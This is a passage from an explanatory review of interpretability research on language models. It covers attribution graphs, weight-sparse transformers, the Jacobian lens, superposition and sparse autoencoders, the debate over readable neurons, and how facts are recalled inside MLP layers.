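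The researchers then suppressed the Dallas features, which weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. In the most convincing test, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that stood for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced that answer. The graph also has a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

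This test shows that the model uses its features for Texas to reach the answer, and that its features for Dallas activate them. It does not show how the weights store the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

#### Sums and rhymes

For "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths at once. One estimates the size of the answer, using features for numbers near 36 and near 60 that lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit. A feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95. When researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, rather than the two paths shown in the graph of its computation.

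The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. One cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960. Adding 1959 to the volume number gives the year of publication, 1995, which the feature helps the model predict. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that the model has a general method for adding last digits. Researchers do not yet know how it recognises that a citation requires addition.

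Arithmetic is also unusually easy to check, because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when a feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled several features when they relied only on examples of text. For instance, they had thought the feature for 6 and 9 represented a sum ending in 5. Most subjects have no complete list of cases to check a label against, so similar mistakes could easily go unnoticed.

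The third case concerns poetry. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, though Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the new line ended with that word 70 percent of the time.

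But they found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Either the model does not always plan its rhymes, or the transcoder has no features for some of the words the model plans.

### What attribution graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even for those, they describe only a small fraction of what the model does. The Dallas and rabbit examples therefore show that such mechanisms exist, but give little evidence of how often the model uses them.

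The method's largest gap is attention. It records what each head copies but does not explain why the head attends where it does. On the Aunt Sally prompt, the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raises the score of "Sally" as the next word. It omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is central to how an induction head works, so the newer method explains less of this example than the older one. The graph for a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended has the same gap. It traces the answer "B" to features that mark option B as correct, but not to anything that explains how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

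Anthropic's researchers have since extended the graphs to cover why attention heads attend where they do, and described the work in a post on their research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The work confirmed some of their earlier guesses, but the researchers still list many open questions about attention.

Another gap comes from the error nodes. When someone used scrambled capital letters to ask the model to write malware, it refused. The researchers could not trace where the refusal came from, because almost everything in the graph at the scrambled tokens was error nodes. This is a problem for safety uses of the method, since people who want to misuse a model often write prompts that look unlike ordinary text.

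The copy may also reach the right answer through steps the model does not use. Ameisen and colleagues could predict fairly well how changing one feature would affect others a few layers later, but their predictions were much worse for features many layers later. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a toy model whose true circuit is known. In that model, a cross-layer transcoder can rewrite a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps, because doing so lowers the penalty on active features.

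This flaw would hide intermediate steps rather than invent them, so it does not cast doubt on the Texas step, which the swap to California supports independently. It casts more doubt on the direct link from Dallas to Austin, because such a transcoder might create that kind of shortcut.

According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode have worked with researchers at Anthropic, which developed the method, to replicate and extend it.

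### Training a model to be readable

Researchers can also try to train a readable model from the start, instead of building a readable copy of an existing one. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by setting all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron therefore has few connections, which makes it harder for the neuron to take part in many unrelated computations.

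They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

One task was to close quoted text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit uses two neurons and one attention head. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, while the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the text is ready to close, the head uses the first neuron's signal as a key to find the opening mark and the second's as a value to copy its type. The circuit has nine connections, and the researchers could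 explain all of them.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list sits inside another. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and another tests whether the average is high enough. Every extra token dilutes the average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would get very long nested lists wrong, and it did. They could also cause errors by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability, which the researchers had not taken apart, made the same mistake on long lists.

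Predicting a failure that nobody has seen yet is strong evidence for an explanation, but the sparse models that made this possible need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of equal ability. Gao and colleagues have struggled to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and think sparse models are unlikely to ever match the best models. They also chose circuits that seemed simple to work out by hand, and each took about a day.

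Sparse models may still help to explain ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, the team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with a translator between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

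### Reading an activation by its effect on later words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation in the middle of a model into a ranked list of words. The method works on Anthropic's production models and does not need a readable copy of the model. An older technique, the logit lens, applies the vocabulary table that produces the model's final scores directly to earlier layers. It works well near the end of the network but gives mostly meaningless words further from the end, because those layers represent things differently.

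The Jacobian lens corrects for this difference. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute a table of numbers:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a derivative, which measures how much each number in h_final,t′ changes when a number in h_ℓ,t changes slightly. The average is over many pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts.

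The researchers read an activation by multiplying it by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual final step, which produces a ranked list of words. Such an activation tends to make the words at the top more likely, either immediately or later in the text. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to any one prompt. The lens also assigns each token a direction in the residual stream, so the researchers can swap one concept for another and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

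#### Does the model reason with these words?

One of the test prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens gives "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, swaps like this changed the answer to the one that fitted the new concept in 70 percent of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54 percent with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

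Exchanging the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than exchanging the numbers, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has computed the answer. If the direction for "spider" simply contained a bit of "8", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

The results could also be circular, because the lens picks out directions by their effect on the output, so changing them should change the output. The researchers therefore represented each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging the model's activations over prompts that imply it. They then split this representation into the part that a small number of lens directions could express and the remainder. The first part accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variation between concepts, but exchanging it changed the answer in 61 percent of trials. Exchanging the remainder changed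 the answer in 28 percent of trials, and in only 6 percent when the researchers held the lens directions at their original values. This is the best evidence in the paper that the model's reasoning passes through these directions.

When Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens gave 21, 42 and then 49 at successively later layers. The lens also supports the earlier finding about rhymes. At the start of the second line of a couplet, it gave "fight" as the planned rhyme. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned word also affected the word before it.

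#### A tenth of the activations

The researchers call this set of representations the J-space and compare it to a "global workspace". The term comes from a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when many parts of the brain can use it at once. The researchers take no position on whether the models have experiences. About 25 lens directions are typically active at a time, and together they account for at most 10 percent of the variance in the model's activations.

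Lens directions account for a small share of the variance but can matter a great deal for some tasks. When the researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions dropped to nearly zero. Its scores on multiple-choice questions and on judging a text's sentiment hardly changed. On school mathematics problems, its scores fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

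The lens directions can be active even when the model does not depend on them. When the model was given a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" was among its top lens words whether it was answering questions about the passage or continuing it. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model called the language French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But when they asked it to continue the passage after the same replacement, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It must therefore also represent the language in some other way, and the lens does not show how it uses that representation to write.

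The method has other limits. It can only name concepts that have a single token, so "prompt injection", a trick in which someone hides instructions in a text, shows up as two separate words. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how they are related. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists make little sense, and the researchers do not know whether the model has nothing of this kind there or the lens fails to detect it. They also cannot tell in advance whether a new task will depend on the J-space.

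Even when the lens works, it shows the intermediate results of a computation but not the operations that connect them. Nanda and colleagues identified the formula their small network used to add two numbers and the neurons that carried it out. The lens shows that Claude gets from "spider" to 8, but not which weights hold the number of legs or how the model looks it up.

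## Are single neurons readable, or are concepts tangled together?

Attribution graphs show what happens in a transcoder, which only approximates the original model. Anthropic's researchers built one because the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed too hard to read. Most interpretability researchers shared that view until 2026, when several groups argued that neurons are much more readable than the field had assumed. If they are right, researchers can study the network directly and avoid the errors of an approximate copy.

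### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. Sometimes the passages share an obvious subject. When they seem unrelated, researchers call the neuron polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread from October 2023, gives two examples. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

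A neuron that responds to several subjects is of little use in an explanation. When it is active, a researcher can't tell which subject is present, and switching it off affects all of them.

### Five features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition. This is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers showed how this could work with a toy model, a tiny network that squeezes a list of numbers into a shorter list and then tries to rebuild the original. If x is the list, with one number per feature, and W is a table of weights, the squeezed version is h = Wx and the rebuilt list is

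x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here Wᵀ is the same table turned on its side, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose h has two dimensions and there are five features, A to E. Only two directions can be perpendicular to each other, so the network could store two features perfectly and ignore the other three. It could also arrange all five directions like the points of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. To read a feature, the network measures how far h extends in that feature's direction. If only A is present, with a value of 1, the reading is 1 for A, 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) for its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the other two. The network then subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, which leaves 0.69 for A and zero for the rest. With slightly longer direction vectors and a correspondingly larger subtraction, A's reading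 is exactly 1.

Errors occur when two features are present together. The arrows for A and C partly cancel, and their sum points at B, which lies between them. B's reading is 0.62, while A and C get 0.19 each. After the subtraction only B is left, so the output shows B, which is absent, and misses A and C, which are present. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a network that represents "dog" and "heart" at the same time might read the result as "apple".

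How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each of the five is present in half of all inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together 81 percent of the time. If each is present in one input in a hundred, that falls to about 0.1 percent, and overlapping directions cause very little error. Astral Codex Ten describes a version of the toy model with 400 features and 30 neurons. When features were common, the network gave 30 of them a neuron each and ignored the rest. As features became rarer, it represented more of them.

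Most features of real text are rare, since few passages mention Colorado or contain Korean. Language models also have far more dimensions than the pentagon example. Two directions picked at random in GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, compared with 0.31 for neighbouring directions in the pentagon.

If a network uses superposition in its neurons, many of them will be polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives several ways this can happen. For instance, a network could represent two features across two neurons as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron then responds to both features, but the two directions are perpendicular, so the features are not in superposition.

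Early evidence from language models was mixed. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) used probes that could read only a few neurons at a time. In the early layers, many neurons each responded to many unrelated word sequences, and identifying any one sequence took a combination of neurons. Some broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code, seemed to have a dedicated neuron.

### Untangling activations with a sparse autoencoder

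If activations are sums of many overlapping directions, a second network might be able to recover them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector of activations x, computes a much longer list of feature activations f, and rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total activation of the features. Without the penalty, the SAE could spread every vector over thousands of features with no clear meaning. Researchers choose λ. A larger value leaves fewer features active but makes the reconstruction worse.

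The pentagon shows why the penalty helps. An SAE that has learned the five directions can rebuild the vector for A with A alone, at a total activation of 1. It could also use A's two neighbours, but each would need an activation of 1.62, for a total of 3.24, so the penalty favours A alone. When A and C are both present, the reconstruction with the lowest total activation is 0.62 of B, so the SAE makes the same mistake as the network. An SAE therefore relies on the features being sparse, just as superposition does.

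In 2023, Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a small language model and found features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and other subjects that no single neuron picked out. In 2024 they found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they held it at a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in its answer to almost any question. This is good evidence that the feature's direction influences what the model writes, though it doesn't show that the SAE found most of what the model represents.

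Reconstruction turned out to be a serious weakness of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when a leading SAE's reconstruction replaces a model's residual stream at one layer, the model usually predicts text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a whole circuit would require replacing the residual stream at several layers at once, which could make the predictions worse.

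Papers had made the loss look small by measuring it on a linear scale. A rise of 0.2 looks harmless unless readers convert it into the equivalent cut in training compute. On the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with a tenth of Chinchilla's weights and a tenth of its training text, and so a hundredth of its training compute, would have a loss of 2.17 instead of 1.97.

It was also hard to know whether an SAE had found anything the model had learned. Researchers trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and found that the usual summary scores often did not distinguish these SAEs from ones trained on trained models. Changing the dictionary's size or λ can also produce different features, so the dictionary is not unique.

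Two results from early 2025 did the most damage to the reputation of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One was AxBench, a set of tests from Stanford researchers that compares ways of detecting a concept in a model's activations and of steering the model towards it. On two of Google's Gemma 2 models, SAEs did worse than much simpler methods. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models better. A better way to detect the concept was to average the activations over texts that contain it and subtract the average over texts that do not. Other researchers have since replied that SAEs can beat simple baselines at steering.

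Google DeepMind's interpretability team then also reported negative results. The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts missing from the detectors' training data. Ordinary linear probes did better than detectors built from SAE features, and they took little compute. DeepMind had already built a public collection of SAEs, using more than a fifth as much compute as it took to train GPT-3. After these results, the team made SAE research a lower priority.

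These scores weaken the case for tolerating an SAE's errors, but they do not show that its features are meaningless. Both comparisons began with concepts the researchers had already chosen. An SAE needs no such choice and may find a concept nobody thought to look for.

### The case for going back to neurons

Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay from October 2026, that the field misread its original evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, had helped to establish the view he now rejects.

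Some of that evidence was a circuit in InceptionV1 that Cammarata found with Chris Olah in 2019. A feature for cars seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs in the next layer. They took this to be superposition, with the network storing "car" among the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now finds that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit like it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's article on the essay, he also now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars simply detects a V shape common to both.

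InceptionV1 had other neurons that nobody could explain, especially in its last layer, where almost none seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames the architecture and weak tools. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements designed to help deep layers learn. He now finds 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

His most informative evidence about images comes from training versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small networks had neurons for broader categories, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If networks packed unrelated things together when they ran short of neurons, the smallest versions should have been the most tangled. Africa (2026) adds in a summary of the essay, *David Africa's Shortform*, that layers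 with very few neurons seemed to stay interpretable, and that SAEs mostly found copies of neurons the network already had.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a less favourable result for another image network, AlexNet, an influential model from 2012. AlexNet's neurons gave a less complete and less understandable account of the network than its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Cammarata could attribute this to AlexNet's old architecture, but that would mean that only some neural networks have readable neurons.

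#### What counts as one job

For language models, Cammarata's main figure comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights. Neurons in recent models differ slightly from those in GPT-3. Each one computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one of them through a curve, and multiplies the result by the other. If g and w are the two lists of input weights, the neuron adds f(g · x)(w · x)u to the residual stream. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the same neuron can add its output vector or subtract it. Cammarata calls these two sides the neuron's poles and counts them separately.

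He estimates that about 90 percent of the poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 percent have two related functions, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. Qwen3-32B has roughly 1.6 million neurons with two poles each, so 2 to 4 percent would be 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

This is a big change from 2023, when the median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 on a 14-point scale for how well a person could interpret it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. Part of the difference comes from the older models and cruder tools in those studies, and part comes from what Cammarata accepts as a single job for a neuron.

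He thinks much of what looks like a mixture is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first responds to one thing, then to similar cases, then to cases similar to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated, but could see the connection by watching the neuron during training.

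Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 percent figure depends on judgement, such as how weak an activation to count. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. His tool sometimes listed unrelated functions for this neuron because it considered only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". In smaller samples that he examined more closely, he estimates that nearer 97 percent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

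An ingenious person can find a connection between almost any two things. Cats and cars share a V shape, but so do many other objects. Records of how a neuron developed are better evidence than a connection found afterwards. A description that predicts when the neuron will fire on new text would be better still.

### Testing the descriptions

In November 2026, Goodfire published such a test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of this model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) first asked how many of the neurons matter. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the chosen experts at every token, the model's loss rose by 2.9 percent.

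They call this effect modest. It looks larger by the standard Bushnaq applied to SAEs, because under the corrected Chinchilla formula a 2.9 percent higher loss corresponds to training with about a sixth of the computing power. That formula describes other models and other text, so the comparison is rough. The result still supports the claim that a minority of neurons account for most of the model's performance at any one token, and that a researcher can start with those.

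Next, Tigges and colleagues examined what the strong activations do. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones it affects, then grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, but say the number of modes is small enough to list.

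AI agents then investigated neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in several ways. In one test, a language model saw only a neuron's description and had to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the passages where the neuron didn't fire were random text. This test is fairly easy, because a description that is too broad can still do well. If a neuron fires only for Colorado, the description "places in the United States" would separate most passages about Colorado from random ones, but it would wrongly predict that the neuron also fires for Utah.

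A more demanding test is to simulate a neuron from its description. The researchers switched off a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a language model had guessed from the description, token by token. These guesses repaired 73 percent of the damage that any such replacement could have repaired. However, this result applies where the neuron is strongly active. Most of a neuron's influence comes from roughly the top 3 percent and bottom 3 percent of its activations, and the descriptions are less precise between those extremes.

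The language model could also use a description to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarised the known examples would be unlikely to make this possible, so this is the best evidence that the descriptions capture something about the neurons themselves. However, a text can activate a neuron strongly without revealing what else activates it.

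### How many neurons does a model need at once?

The finding that most neurons can be switched off comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, the group let loss rise by at most 2.9 percent, Goodfire's figure, and measured how many neurons it had to keep at each token.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models (those without separate experts).

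| Family | Weights, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also points out that Goodfire's percentage excludes the Qwen model's one shared expert, which is active at every token alongside the experts that the router picks. Tigges and colleagues left this shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert's neurons too, the share that the model kept rose from 7.8 to about 18 percent. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 percent of them to stay within the limit.

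The router can also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends mostly computer code to one expert, the neurons there will seem to respond only to code. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this test on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on what the token is.

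This is consistent with the estimate that 90 percent of poles have one main function, but it limits how useful readable neurons are. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a complete account of how the largest Gemma 3 model processes a single token would have to include about 286,000 of them. Answering a particular question may require far fewer. In November 2025, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, built neuron circuits that were as small and as faithful to the model as circuits built from SAE features.

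### What a neuron adds to the stream

Researchers usually label a neuron by the text that activates it, but a neuron can fire in unrelated situations and have the same effect in each. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, therefore studied the fixed vector that each neuron adds to or subtracts from the residual stream. They interpreted these vectors with the Jacobian lens, which translates a direction in the residual stream into words.

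Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, fires in a passage about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in a passage about the author of the Gospel of John. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is polysemantic, because it responds to unrelated topics. But in both passages it makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention "John".

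Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure and Goodfire's 90 percent measure different things. Shone and Dunlap's count would not include a neuron that uses its two poles to add unrelated concepts at different times. The lens can also identify only concepts that have a single token, so it may miss some of what a neuron adds.

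Researchers had worried that each layer might represent concepts differently, so that a vector for "John" in layer 10 would mean something else in layer 28. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs between layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Labels from different layers can therefore be compared, which makes it easier to follow a concept through the network. Shone and Dunlap also traced facts to groups of neurons with related meanings.

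SAEs had done poorly in comparisons with simple alternatives, so it matters how neurons compare with them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons to detect harmful text. These usually did better than keyword searches but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Since neurons need no extra training, they gave better results for the effort than SAEs did, but this is no reason to give up trained classifiers.

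### Where concepts may still overlap

Even if every neuron has one job, the residual stream they share has too few dimensions to keep their outputs separate. In Qwen3-32B, 1.6 million neurons write to a stream with 5,120 dimensions, so their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and most must overlap with many others.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that something like superposition compresses features in the residual stream, where space is limited, but she doesn't expect it in the MLP neurons. She argues that if superposition occurred everywhere, the small errors it introduces would interfere with each other until they drowned out the computation, and correcting them would probably take more resources than superposition saved. She also argues that a model could store many facts without superposition in its neurons.

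Linsefors also cites evidence from VPD, a method Goodfire uses to take apart a model's weights, whereas SAEs take apart its activations. Broadly, VPD splits each large table of weights into a sum of simple components, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Training favours components that can be switched off on most texts without changing the model's output, so a researcher can list the few that matter for a given text.

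If superposition packed many separate mechanisms into each neuron, this method should find more components than there are neurons. It found fewer active components than neurons in the MLP layers. This supports Linsefors, provided that the method finds most of the mechanisms. The count would be too low if the method missed rare mechanisms or merged several into one component.

Anthropic's interpretability team has not adopted this view. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still treats neurons as polysemantic, and it describes a problem that would remain even if each neuron represented a single concept. When two components overlap in the residual stream, the weights connect them whether or not the connection is useful to the model. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many connections between features that were never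 active together in millions of tokens. Someone who read only the weights could mistake such a connection for part of the model's reasoning. Clear labels on the neurons would not prevent this mistake, because they don't show which connections matter.

Some concepts may also be too complicated for a single direction to represent. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* reviews evidence that models arrange the days of the week and the months in loops, and years along a curve. The small network that adds modulo 113 arranges its numbers in circles too, and no neuron in it stands for the number 31. To understand the arithmetic, Nanda and colleagues had to see how the neurons worked together. Cammarata accepts that it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

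Hewitt (2026) goes further in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* and doubts that directions can be treated as concepts at all. He trained a single steering vector (a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) that steered the model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but produced an unrelated task when added together. A neuron also adds a fixed vector at varying strength, so its effect when weakly active may not be a fainter version of its effect when strongly active. But Hewitt searched for vectors with this property, so the experiments show that a model can behave this way, not how often it does.

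### Can 90 percent and 0.01 percent both be right?

Reactions to Cammarata's essay ranged from calling it a major moment in the history of science to dismissing it. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford, who worked on AxBench, considers it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. That is a fair description of parts of the October essay, which Cammarata presents as a working hypothesis, but less fair to the experiments Goodfire published three weeks after Potts's comment appeared. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

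Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to explain neural networks mathematically, objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Hilton estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. The press account doesn't specify what this is a percentage of, so readers can't check the figure or compare it directly with Cammarata's 90 percent.

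The two could be compatible, because a label captures very little of what a neuron computes. Each neuron in Qwen3-32B has about 15,000 weights. From the label "Colorado", we may learn when the neuron fires strongly and roughly what it adds, but not how those weights pick out Colorado, what the neuron's weak activations contribute, or how its output combines with that of thousands of others. Researchers could therefore find sensible labels for 90 percent of neurons and still be able to reproduce only a tiny fraction of the computation from their explanations.

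One could test this by replacing many neurons at once with simulations based on their descriptions and measuring how well the model still predicts text. Nanda and colleagues similarly replaced most of the neurons in their small network with formulas. Goodfire's figure of 73 percent is for one neuron at a time, with the rest of the model left intact.

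## What happens inside a model when it recalls a fact?

A label such as "Colorado" describes when a neuron fires, but it doesn't explain how a model gets from the name of something to a fact about it. Researchers have studied that step closely, using short prompts that name a subject and a relation and stop just before the answer, called the attribute. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the subject is Angela Merkel, the relation is having a mother tongue, and the attribute is German. The prompt doesn't contain the word "German", so the model has to get it from its weights.

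The standard account of how it does this goes as follows, assuming that each name is one token:

1. At the token "Merkel", attention heads in the early layers bring in information from "Angela", so the vector there represents the full name.
2. MLP layers add attributes of the person to the same vector, such as German, chancellor, politician and Berlin.
3. At the last token, "is", attention heads collect information about the relation. Later heads then use it to pull the language out of the vector at "Merkel".

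*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised version of the lookup for Michael Jordan. One neuron fires when the features for "Michael" and "Jordan" are both present, and its output weights activate the features for "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". Here, a single weight could hold the fact that Jordan plays basketball. Real models are more complicated, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

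### An MLP layer as a lookup table

The idea that MLP layers look things up goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They pointed out that an MLP layer does almost the same arithmetic as a key-value memory, a table that a program searches by similarity. Call a neuron's input weights its key, k, and its output weights its value, v. The usual formula for the layer's output, with x as the incoming vector and f as the neurons' curve, then becomes

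MLP(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The product x · kᵢ measures how well the vector x matches kᵢ, the key of neuron i. The layer adds up all the values, each weighted in proportion to its match, so it returns a blend of every entry that matches to some degree rather than the single entry a dictionary would return.

Any MLP layer fits this formula, even an untrained one, so learning what training puts in the table requires examining a trained model. Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled 160 neurons and gave graduate students the 25 passages that best matched each neuron's key. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", while more of those in the upper layers concerned a subject, such as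 television shows.

To read a value, the researchers converted it into word scores, as the logit lens does, and took the highest-scoring word. In the top layers, this word matched the next word of the key's best passage up to 3.5 percent of the time. That rate is low, though thousands of times higher than the 0.0004 percent expected by chance. In the lower layers, where the logit lens works poorly, the rate was close to zero.

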